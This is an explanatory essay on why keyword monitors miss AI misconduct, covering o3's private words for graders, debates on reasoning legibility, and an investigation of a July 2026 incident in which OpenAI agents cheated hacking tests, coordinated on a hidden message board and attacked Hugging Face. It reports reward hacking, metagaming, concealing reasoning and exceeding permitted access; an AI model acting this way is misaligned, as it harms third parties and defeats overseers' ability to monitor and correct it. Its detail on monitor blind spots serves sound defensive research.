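The plaintiff's query matched 69 times as many documents as the defendant's and still missed more than half of the relevant ones. Oard and colleagues warn that the estimates for single requests are rough. They also counted a document as irrelevant if none of the competing systems or negotiated queries had retrieved it, so true recall may have been lower. Vocabulary may not explain every miss, because the documents were scans and the software that converted them to text sometimes made errors.

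### What a longer list adds

Broadening a keyword list helps less and less because each added term tends to be rarer than the ones before it. Suppose writers refer to a certain kind of misconduct with one wording 20% of the time, a second 12% of the time and a third 8% of the time, and the remaining mentions are spread over many rarer wordings. A list of the three most common terms finds 20 + 12 + 8 = 40% of mentions.

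Suppose 100 transcripts each mention the misconduct once, and every entry on the list also matches 2,000 harmless transcripts that no other entry matches. Suppose also that the tail begins with ten wordings that have a 2% share each, followed by 20 with 1% each.

| Entries on the list | Mentions found | Harmless transcripts flagged | Harmless flags per case gained at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
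| 1 | 20% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 32% | 4,000 | 167 |
| 3 | 40% | 6,000 | 250 |
| 13 | 60% | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| 33 | 80% | 66,000 | 2,000 |

The first three entries find 40 cases, and the next 30 find 40 more. Precision falls from 0.7% with three entries to 0.1% with 33. In practice the later entries may be even less precise, because many of the rarer ways to describe misconduct use everyday words. Adding "situation" would have found some of the missing accident documents, along with many unrelated ones.

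The table also assumes that the analyst knows each wording's share of mentions and adds the most common wordings first. Under these shares, two people would choose the same wording only about 7% of the time, so an analyst's first guess from intuition would cover about 7% of mentions on average, compared with 20% for the most common wording. Reading known cases before writing the list is therefore worthwhile, although it reveals only the wordings used in those cases.

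A word list's recall for transcripts, meaning the share of transcripts with misconduct that it flags, depends on how often agents mention the misconduct and how much their wording varies, as well as on the share of mentions the list covers. If an agent mentions its misconduct three times and chooses its words independently each time, a list that covers 40% of mentions has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of matching at least once. If the agent repeats its first wording, the chance stays at 40%. If it never describes the misconduct, a list of descriptive words has nothing to match.

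### Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts

Even a random sample that turns up no misconduct puts a limit on how many cases a list has missed. Suppose a share q of the unflagged transcripts contain misconduct. The chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

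If the true share were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound and call this shortcut the "rule of three".

In the example of a million transcripts, the list flagged 60 cases of misconduct and left 979,942 transcripts unflagged. Clean samples of different sizes would support these conclusions, at five minutes per transcript:

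| Transcripts read, all clean | Upper bound on misses | Lowest recall consistent with the bound | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,800 | 0.6% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 980 | 6% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 98 | 38% | 2,500 hours |
| 60,000 | 49 | 55% | 5,000 hours |

If an analyst reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no missed cases, there could still be about 1,000 of them in the full set. Lowering that upper limit to 50 takes about 60,000 readings with no missed cases found. A clean sample of 3,000 is also weak evidence that the list is good, because even with the example's 40 missed cases, a sample of that size would be clean 88% of the time.

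A sample of 60,000 would probably include some of the 40 missed cases, two or three on average, and each one found raises the upper bound. The bound is about 4.7/n with one missed case in the sample and about 6.3/n with two, so finding two in 60,000 would give a bound of about 103 misses. The analyst could at least use the wording of those two cases to improve the list.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every case of misconduct. If the reader misses half the bad transcripts, the bound doubles to 6/n, whether the reader is a person or a language model. Private vocabulary makes misses more likely, since the reader may not know what the words mean.

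Analysts can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling where misses are likely, as Blair and Maron did. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts come from agents that had access to customers' passwords. If an analyst reads 3,000 of these at random and finds no misconduct, the upper bound for the group is 20 misses. This sample provides no bound for the other 959,942 unflagged transcripts, so the analyst needs a separate reason to think misconduct there is rare or less serious.

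## A model's private vocabulary in its own reasoning

A model can develop private vocabulary even when it writes only for itself, in its chain of thought. An odd use of a word counts as private vocabulary only if the model repeats it often enough to rule out a slip. The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. As training went on, o3 increasingly wrote "watchers" and "scoreboard" when reasoning about whoever or whatever might be checking its work.

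An analyst looking for that reasoning would probably search for "grader", "monitor" and "evaluation", and would miss passages that used only the other words. Reading the text only partly solves the problem, because if a model playing a factory clerk writes that the watchers might check, a reader could easily assume it means the factory's inspectors.

### Odd text that isn't private vocabulary

Reasoning text can look strange for several reasons, and often no word in it has a new meaning.

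| Kind of text | Example | What the odd words mean |
|---|---|---|
| Private vocabulary | "watchers" for the people or programs grading a test | Something definite that outsiders wouldn't guess |
| Filler | "vantage illusions parted" in the middle of a chemistry problem | Apparently nothing |
| Repetitive loop | The same 14-word phrase written 14 times in a row | Apparently nothing |
| Shorthand | "Dg" for "Dog" | The usual thing, in a shorter spelling |
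| Language mixing | 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence | The usual thing, in another language |

Shorthand and language mixing can make a keyword search miss relevant passages. An analyst can reduce these misses by adding abbreviations and translations to the keyword list. Filler is more likely to cause false alarms. In one chemistry problem, o3 wrote "we can circumvent by disclaim" while choosing between multiple-choice options. "Circumvent" is a natural word to include in a list of misconduct keywords, but nothing in that passage suggests that o3 was getting around a rule.

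Language mixing is easy to measure because a program can count characters from other scripts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. It found that non-Latin scripts made up 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens and 0.55% of those of GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI coding model. Apollo also reported that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, so a bilingual reader could usually follow the text.

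No such count exists for private vocabulary, because a word like "watchers" is correctly spelled English, and someone has to work out what the model means by it.

### How o3's words changed during training

The evidence on "watchers" comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a model is given. One of their scenarios tests whether a model that keeps records for an organisation will falsify the log when it finds values above a permitted limit. Reasoning about the organisation's auditors would not count as metagaming, because they are part of the story, but reasoning about the program that scores the test does. o3 did a good deal of metagaming. In one excerpt, it speculated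 that its score might depend on the "presence of certain keywords".

OpenAI had saved copies of o3, called checkpoints, during a stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to make the more successful attempts more likely. This training was meant to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined each checkpoint's use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios, and counted how often each word referred to something outside the scenario's story.

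Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later ones used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. The two increases multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model first writes "scoreboard" 10 times per million words, and 10% of those uses refer to its grader. Later it writes the word 100 times per million, and 60% of the uses refer to its grader. The word has become 10 times as common, but its use for the grader has become 60 times as common, rising from 1 to 60 per million words.

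A keyword's precision depends on how often it is used in each of its senses, and that mix can change during training. An analyst who estimated the mix for "scoreboard" from an early checkpoint would have dropped the word from the list as useless, but that estimate would have been badly wrong by the end of training.

The counts come from five scenarios taken from earlier research on scheming. OpenAI first chose them because they were technically easy to integrate, and the post says there is no principled reason for combining these five in particular. It also gives no error rate for sorting the uses, though even a person sometimes finds it hard to tell whether "they" in a model's reasoning are characters or graders. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because in the log scenario the share of runs with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about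 the same.

### Why people had to read the transcripts

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that finding "watchers" and similar terms took extensive manual review. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" were much easier to find. For those, researchers could compare how often each word occurred in the reasoning with how often it occurred in ordinary web text:

score(w) = frequency of w in the reasoning / frequency of w on the web

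Schoen and colleagues used this method in an earlier paper and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as on the web. A ratio that large puts the word at the top of the list, where a reader can see that something is wrong without understanding the word.

A word that takes on a new meaning in a model's reasoning may still have an unremarkable frequency ratio. Suppose "watchers" occurs five times per million words on the web, where people write about birdwatchers and market watchers, and 50 times per million in a model's reasoning. Its ratio is 10. Many harmless words would have higher ratios, because words like "function" and "variable" are far more common in reasoning about programming tasks than on the web. The ratio also stays the same if a model uses a word as often as before but with a different meaning.

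Comparing frequencies can therefore produce a list of candidate terms, but a person then has to read passages to learn what they mean. This is slow because one example is seldom enough. For example, one of the five scenarios was a repeated game in which the model tried to maximise its score, and "scoreboard" is an ordinary word to use in that setting.

### "Redwood" as a general word for testing

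Names can become private vocabulary too. When METR evaluated GPT-5, the model sometimes realised it was being evaluated but credited the test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. METR treated this as a mistake about who had written the test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest it may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across their five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". Some uses appeared when the model was recalling similar tasks that it may have made up, such as one about mine safety. The meanings varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

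If the model uses "Redwood" loosely to mean a test, an investigator who took the word literally would conclude that the model held a false belief about its situation, when it had correctly recognised that it was being tested. It is hard to tell from a single passage which reading is right, but the range of uses favours the looser one, because a model that was simply wrong about the test's author would have less reason to write "Redwood" in so many other contexts.

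Once an analyst knows about such a word, it can be a good keyword. "Redwood" has few routine uses in most office work, so a match in o3's transcripts would often point to reasoning about tests. "Scoreboard" would be a worse keyword because programmers build scoreboards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, a monitor flagged and people confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. If 0.5% of conversations mentioned a scoreboard for ordinary reasons, a search of a million conversations would return about 5,000 harmless matches. Even if the search also caught all 100 cases of metagaming, they would make up only about 2% of the matches.

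Private vocabulary also makes it harder to interpret a drop in what monitors detect. In the log scenario, written metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3. The post says that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or not to write down this reasoning. In principle, a model could also keep writing it in words the monitor doesn't recognise, though nothing in the post suggests that this explains the drop.

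### Testing whether an odd word carries meaning

Reading a model's reasoning can suggest what a word means, but to show that the word affects what the model does, a researcher has to change the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model in the log scenario writes "the watchers might check" and then leaves the log alone. A researcher can keep the reasoning before that sentence, edit the sentence, and let the model continue from there 100 times. The numbers below are invented.

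| Version of the reasoning | Falsified logs in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| "The watchers might check" (original) | 40 |
| "The graders might check" | 41 |
| "The company's inspectors might check" | 57 |
| Sentence removed | 60 |
| A different, unimportant sentence removed | 42 |

Each rate comes from 100 continuations, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven points. A gap of one or two points is no evidence of a difference, but a gap of 20 would rarely occur by chance. The model falsified more logs without the sentence, so the sentence was affecting its behaviour. Replacing "watchers" with "graders" made no visible difference, but replacing it with "inspectors" did, which suggests that "watchers" referred to somebody outside the story.

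The last row of the table is a control. Any edit produces text that the model didn't write, and this alone could change its behaviour. Without a control, a researcher could mistake that effect for evidence about the word.

If deleting a word from a model's reasoning changes nothing, that does not show that the word was meaningless, because the model may have made its decision earlier or may restate the same thought later. Schoen expects that deleting "watchers" or "Redwood" would harm a model's reasoning, while deleting 50 repetitions of "marinade illusions" probably wouldn't. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks much of o3's odd text serves no purpose, but agrees that deleting the odd terms would probably cause trouble, because o3 has adapted to their presence. A drop in performance after a deletion could therefore mean that the word carried information or only that the model had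 adapted to seeing it. Replacing the word with a plain synonym helps separate these explanations, because a synonym keeps the information but removes the familiar word.

Paraphrasing tests a whole passage. Another model rewrites the reasoning in plain English, and the original model continues from the rewritten version. If it does just as well, plain English can express everything the odd wording did. If it does worse, the original words may have been useful, or the paraphrasing model may have left out meaning it didn't understand.

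The simplest test is to ask the model what the words mean. nostalgebraist gave o3 the string "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and asked it to think until it had worked out the meaning. o3 counted letters, tried initials and synonyms, and considered a cipher. Partway through, it fell into a loop of the words it was trying to explain, then continued without mentioning the connection.

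nostalgebraist took this as a sign that the words had no meaning for o3. Schoen replied that OpenAI's models keep their private reasoning in a separate channel from the messages they receive, so a model might use a word competently when reasoning and still fail to explain it when a user asks. nostalgebraist's answer was that o3 had failed to make the connection even when both the question and the odd text were in its reasoning. The experiment is fairly persuasive about filler, but "watchers" in a sentence about being caught is a different case, because the surrounding words give it a sense.

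A model's definition of its own word also needs checking. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using example answers that shared some feature, such as being wrong or being short. They then asked the model what the word meant, put its definition into a prompt in place of the word, and measured whether the model still gave the same kind of answers.

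Some of the definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. If a model's private words work this way, a thesaurus won't help an analyst find them, and a researcher who tests only substitutes that make sense to people may miss the one that works. The experiment shows that a model can treat two words as equivalent when people wouldn't, but because the researchers deliberately trained these new words, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

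### Does training change word meanings by default?

Schoen argues that models trained on outcomes will drift in their use of words unless something prevents it. Two pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, disagree. All three accept that o3's reasoning was unusually odd, and none thinks it invented a whole new language. They differ on whether o3 shows what normally happens to a model or only the result of one company's training.

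Schoen argues that when training scores only the result of a task, the model isn't rewarded for wording its reasoning in any particular way. People keep their words close to the usual meanings because other people have to understand them, but a model reasoning for itself has no such listener. Schoen compares the resulting language to private notes, which make sense to their writer and to hardly anyone else.

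1a3orn's best evidence concerns the related idea that models compress their reasoning into a denser code to save space. DeepSeek V3.2 was trained with a penalty on length, and its reasoning gets terser as it works through a long puzzle. In puzzles about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But each of these abbreviations takes two tokens, one more than the full word. 1a3orn counted 92 tokens in one abbreviated passage and 89 after writing the words out. The model also wrote 也不知到 for 也不知道, replacing the last character with one that sounds the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, so the model presumably learned it from their hurried writing.

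This is good evidence that DeepSeek's shorthand imitates human notes. It is less informative about drift, since a word can change its meaning without saving any space. For example, "watchers" is a letter longer than "graders". 1a3orn accepted that aimless drift was a separate possibility the shorthand evidence did not rule out, but thought it unlikely given how developers train models. 1a3orn also suggested that the use of "watchers" might only embellish the word's normal sense. Schoen rejected that description, citing counts of several terms across checkpoints.

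Schoen also cites evidence from other developers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and the model's reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek added such examples when it made the successor, R1. Meta reported that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning because it lowers the model's rewards, but can increase later if some gibberish attempts happen to succeed and the training reinforces them.

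nostalgebraist accepts that Meta's result is some evidence that training can reinforce gibberish, but finds R1-Zero much easier to read than o3. There is also a puzzle in the measurements. The researcher Jozdien scored several models for illegible reasoning and gave R1-Zero 4.59 and R1 4.30, so DeepSeek's examples of readable reasoning seem to have made little difference. nostalgebraist, who has found R1 perfectly readable, suspects that some of the companies hosting it had set it up badly, which can make a model produce nearly random words. Jozdien replied that the illegible text also came from hosts that were not marked as running a compressed version of the model. If the scores are right, they support Schoen's view that illegible reasoning is common, but they weaken the claim that DeepSeek's countermeasures explain why R1 is readable.

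The strongest objection to Schoen is that many other models write fairly plain English. nostalgebraist lists models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other developers, some of them more capable than o3, so good reasoning doesn't require odd language. Schoen agrees, but argues that if a developer has trained a model to reason plainly, its plain reasoning is little evidence of how it would reason without that training. Outsiders rarely know whether a developer has done this.

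Anthropic's Claude models show how hard this is to settle. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalised Claude's reasoning before Claude 4.5, and that the reasoning didn't become less legible when it stopped. nostalgebraist's explanation, which is a good starting point, is that the newer models had first trained on reasoning written by the older ones, and reinforcement learning kept them reasoning in a similar way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a similar sequence as common practice, with training on long examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

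Schoen counts the older models' reasoning as a source of pressure towards legibility that was passed on to the newer models. Anthropic also accidentally showed the reasoning of several recent models to the system that graded them, which may have rewarded plain writing. nostalgebraist complains that on this view no observation could count against drift, because illegible reasoning is taken as confirmation and legible reasoning can always be explained by a developer's unseen intervention.

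o3 itself has an awkward result for both sides. OpenAI did train o3's reasoning text directly, during safety training, and Schoen found to his own surprise that this seems to have caused most of the looping "disclaim disclaim illusions" text. The loops therefore can't be evidence of what outcome-based training does. But the change in "watchers" came earlier, before any safety training, so that part of Schoen's case survives. It also means that direct training on the reasoning doesn't reliably make it more readable, which weakens Schoen's explanation for why other developers' models are so plain.

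The o3 counts are good evidence that word meanings can change during outcome-based training. They don't show that this is the default, because they come from one training run, and outsiders don't know what the reasoning of most of the other models was trained on. A fair test would be to give several models with different starting points the same outcome-based training, with and without pressure on the reasoning text, and count the senses of the same words at each checkpoint. If meanings drifted only in the models that began with odd reasoning, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much more plausible than Schoen's.

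### How readable current models are

o3 is now an old model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the o3 word counts can't show whether Astra uses "watchers" in the same way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do report that written metagaming also increased in more recent training runs, but their counts of word meanings cover only o3. Schoen has said elsewhere that the reasoning of GPT-5 and similar models is much closer to normal English, while 1a3orn suspects that some odd words persisted because OpenAI trained newer models partly on o3's reasoning.

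Recent studies mostly measure whether models need to write their reasoning down and whether they can control what they write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

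凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

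OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that the model controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. It concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

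None of these figures measures private vocabulary. A model that solves a problem without writing any steps leaves nothing for a monitor to misread, and a model that omits a topic on request may use every remaining word in its normal sense. Missing steps, omitted topics and private words all have much the same effect on a keyword monitor, because the listed words don't appear. A human reader is much better off with private words, because they are on the page and someone who reads enough examples can learn what they mean.

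The distinction also affects how to read OpenAI's newer figures on "verbalized metagaming" in GPT-6 Astra, meaning written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI revised the system card, its published account of the model's safety tests, to stress that the measure covers only what the model writes. A low figure could mean that the model seldom reasons about its graders, that it does so without writing, or that it writes about them in terms the measuring system doesn't recognize.

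Developers may be able to make reasoning more informative again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. It improved monitoring in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one because training had compressed it and in another because the model had learned to evade a monitor. The reward uses no monitor and no human labels, so the model isn't trained to suit a particular reader. For the same reason, the reward may not do much to discourage private vocabulary. If a model always wrote "gardening" before deleting files, its reasoning would be very informative about its output, but a search for "delete" would still miss it.

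## Shared jargon among agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Unlike a model reasoning for itself, agents that write to one another have to use words their readers understand, but those words can still baffle anyone outside the group. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and investigators later struggled to read the messages.

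### How groups arrive at shared words

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used a game to explain how a signal can have a meaning without anyone having agreed on it. A sender sees which of two states the world is in, say rain or sun, and sends one of two signals, "blip" or "blop". A receiver sees only the signal and picks an umbrella or sunglasses. Both players win if the receiver's choice suits the weather and lose if it doesn't.

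If the sender uses "blip" for rain and the receiver answers "blip" with an umbrella, they always win. They would do just as well with the signals swapped. Once they have settled into either habit, neither can gain by changing alone, because a sender who switched signals would leave the receiver with the wrong equipment. With n states, n signals and n actions, there are n! equally good systems, or 120 when n is five. The players can also get stuck in a useless habit where the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver ignores it.

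An eavesdropper who hears only "blip" and "blop" can count them but can't tell which one means rain without also seeing the weather or whether someone takes an umbrella.

People usually start with words that already mean something. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave eight pairs of students identical sets of 12 abstract figures and put a screen between the partners. One partner, the director, had to get the other to arrange the figures in a particular order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last.

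The short label works because both partners remember the longer description. In a later experiment, reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), directors did six rounds with one partner and then switched to another. The new partner had spent the first six rounds in one of four positions, with eight groups of students for each position.

| What the new partner had done | Director's words per figure, last round with old partner | Director's words per figure, first round with new partner |
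|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director and seen the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video, with a view of the figures | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard everything but not seen the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Been in another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Listeners who had heard every label without seeing the figures needed more words than complete newcomers did, although the time they took was not reliably different. Overhearing the labels brought no visible benefit. The experiment can't show how many of the extra words were due to the listeners' confusion and how many to the directors expecting them to be confused. Someone who reads a message log without knowing what the writers were looking at is in much the same position as these listeners.

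### What happened in July 2026

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another, and turned part of an internal software store into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how their tests were scored. About 95%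 of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. Much of their vocabulary came from the mistaken belief that OpenAI had a grader that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way.

### The agents' vocabulary

| Term | Usual meaning | Meaning on the board |
|---|---|---|
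| poisoned | Harmed by poison or, in computer security, tampered with | Having seen one's flag by illegitimate means |
| causal | To do with cause and effect | Describing a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag |
| permadeath | In video games, a death that the player can't undo | Losing any realistic chance of completing one's own task |
| HOLD | Grip, or wait | An instruction to leave something alone for now |
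| RESETWATCH | None | Tracking when the agents' working environments reset |

Unlike "blip", most of these terms build on an existing meaning. Readers who know the agents' situation can see the connection, but others could easily misread the terms. An investigator who found one agent calling another "poisoned" might suspect corrupted training data or hidden instructions from an outsider. The agent meant that the other had already spoiled its own chances of passing and so had little to lose by volunteering for a risky experiment.

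A keyword monitor that listed "poison" would have flagged these messages, and many of the flags would have been correct, because agents used "poisoned" to describe an agent that had seen an answer it shouldn't have. But an analyst who took the word to mean corrupted data would have been right only by luck, and might have removed it from the list after finding none. The word also had more than one meaning on the board. One agent told others to "PREPARE_POISON" before an expected reset, apparently in the older security sense of planting altered files.

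The agents' spelling also interferes with keyword searches. They ran words together or joined them with underscores, as in "firstflagPOISONED" and "I_HOLD". Most regular expression tools treat an underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word search for "HOLD" misses "I_HOLD". If the analyst turns off whole-word matching, a search for "poisoned" also matches "UNPOISONED", which agents used for the opposite condition.

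Wijk and colleagues traced how one convention, the personal mailbox, took hold. On July 9, an agent created a directory as its mailbox and announced it on the board, but nobody ever posted in the directory. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, created its own version and called it an inbox. Within minutes it set out to message another agent, found that this agent had no inbox, and posted on the main board as usual. Hours later, a third agent inspected another agent's inbox and copied the idea. Its own inbox eventually collected 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used some kind of mailbox through the end of July 13.

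The failed mailbox illustrates Lewis's point that a signal is worthless until somebody responds to it. The episode also left the group with two names for one thing, so a search for "MAILBOX" would miss everything in an "INBOX". Ordinary vocabulary mismatch can therefore occur within a private vocabulary too.

The figure-sorting experiments explain less of what happened, because the message that started the main board was already cryptic, with no earlier conversation to abbreviate. It asked for ideas about a bug with "NO_CONSUMER", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. Other agents often understood messages like this immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Messages also had a character limit, which gave the agents a reason to be brief. Nobody measured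 whether the agents' references to the same thing became shorter over time, so the comparison with the students is only an analogy.

There is little sign that the agents chose these words to hide their meaning from people. The investigators found that the agents' written reasoning contained many plans to fool the automated scorer but showed only rare and weak concern about avoiding detection by humans. That finding rests largely on searches by language models, which made mistakes, but it fits the vocabulary, since an agent trying to hide from human readers would have little reason to write "TASK_IMPOSSIBLE".

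The investigators say they don't know what one agent meant by "BIND_FORGE", and they tentatively read "oracle" as the information an experiment would produce. When they paraphrased agents' reasoning, they put angle brackets around the parts whose meaning they were unsure of.

### How the investigators misread "PHASEONE"

The term "PHASEONE" kept appearing in messages and in agents' reasoning. At first the investigators thought it referred to a phase in one of the large projects the agents were running. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent.

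The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, which involved a program with "PhaseOne" in its name. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and chose a similar name. The second agent had much more of its budget left, so the founder handed over its notes. "PHASEONE" usually meant the second agent.

Mistaking "PHASEONE" for a stage in a plan concealed who was organising the work. While the successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced to it.

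Other names were just as misleading. One agent was called CURRENT, another's name began with EARLY, and many had names that looked like dates, such as APR05. Searching a technical log for "current" would return mostly ordinary uses of the word, and even a person reading "GO_CURRENT" might not realise that it contained a name. For a while, the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent.

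The investigators solved the problem of unreadable messages by getting more transcripts, which let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They also had language models match important messages with the agents that had read them, and record what the writers were working on and how the readers reacted. A message that is unreadable on its own can become clear once an investigator knows what problem its author had and what its reader did next.

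### Sorting 1.2 million entries with patterns

Agents began their messages with the letters "zz", and OpenAI gave the investigators all 1,200,597 board entries that started this way. The investigators and their AI assistants wrote regular expressions to sort the entries by type.

| Type | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 | 87.3% |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 | 3.1% |
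| Questions and requests | 19,327 | 1.6% |
| Results | 6,753 | 0.6% |
| Coordination | 3,854 | 0.3% |
| Automated logs | 3,146 | 0.3% |
| Uncategorised | 81,751 | 6.8% |

The patterns categorised about 93% of all entries, but only 46% (70,677 of 152,428) of those that the investigators did not identify as pieces of files. The overall figure is higher because agents split each file across many entries, so just 5,855 files account for over a million of them.

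Neither percentage is the patterns' recall for messages, because nobody knows how many of the 81,751 uncategorised entries are messages. Wijk and colleagues think that most are pieces of files and only a few thousand are messages. This has some support, since 46,359 of the uncategorised entries had matched a file-like pattern but couldn't be confirmed as parts of files. If 5,000 of the uncategorised entries were messages, the patterns would have categorised 70,677 of 75,677 messages, or 93%. If all of them were, the share would be 46%. Someone who knew the board would narrow this range considerably by reading a random sample of a few hundred uncategorised entries.

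Some entries may also be in the wrong category. The investigators checked samples for misplaced entries but gave no error rates. AI assistants had written the details of most of the patterns, and the investigators were not fully confident that the patterns worked as intended.

The file category is the most trustworthy because its test didn't depend on anyone's choice of words. The investigators started with deliberately broad patterns, then had a program put the matching pieces in order and try to decode them. This produced 4,489 readable files, which accidental matches would rarely produce. The other files in the category were damaged or incomplete but had clear signs of being files. Signed messages had a similar test. Late in the incident, some agents began attaching cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, so a program could check each candidate against the 19 public keys that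 agents had posted. It found 429 signed messages by the end of July 13.

Other counts had no such test, and the investigators expected large errors in several of them.

| Target | Count | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated logs | 3,146 | Very far from complete, because agents kept inventing new formats |
| Messages addressed to a particular agent | 24,778 | Probably much too low, because the rule was strict |
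| Automatic reports that the scorer had run | 351 | Mostly false positives, because agents often set the reports off by accident |

The false positives in the last row have the same wording as the real reports because an agent's accident and the scorer's arrival triggered the same kind of message. A better pattern could not separate them.

The published patterns can also easily produce misleading counts, because most of them depend on the word straight after "zz". A note that told other agents to HOLD would count as information if it began with NOTE. A request that named both its sender and its recipient wouldn't count as addressed to anyone if it began with ASK, because the rule for addressed messages accepts only opening words associated with replies. An offer of help would count as a result, because OFFER is on the list for results. The figure of 3,854 coordination messages is the number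 of messages that opened with certain words, and agents coordinated in many other messages.

### Two ways of finding the transcripts

The investigators also needed the transcripts of the agents behind the messages. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had collected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, its internal systems and the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

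To find out what their transcripts were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages, 15 of which were about the attack. They could find the author in their transcripts for only three of the 15. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. The sample is so small that three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then checked around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for some failures to trace messages whose authors were in the set, it estimated that roughly 30% of the attack messages had an author there.

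For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search. It searched ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for a single string, the path of the board's storage area followed by "zz". This matched 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then took another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the action. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because transcripts had gaps or ended early.

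| | Intrusion indicators | Path string added |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Estimated coverage | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |
| Coverage of what | Messages about the attack | All activity on the board |

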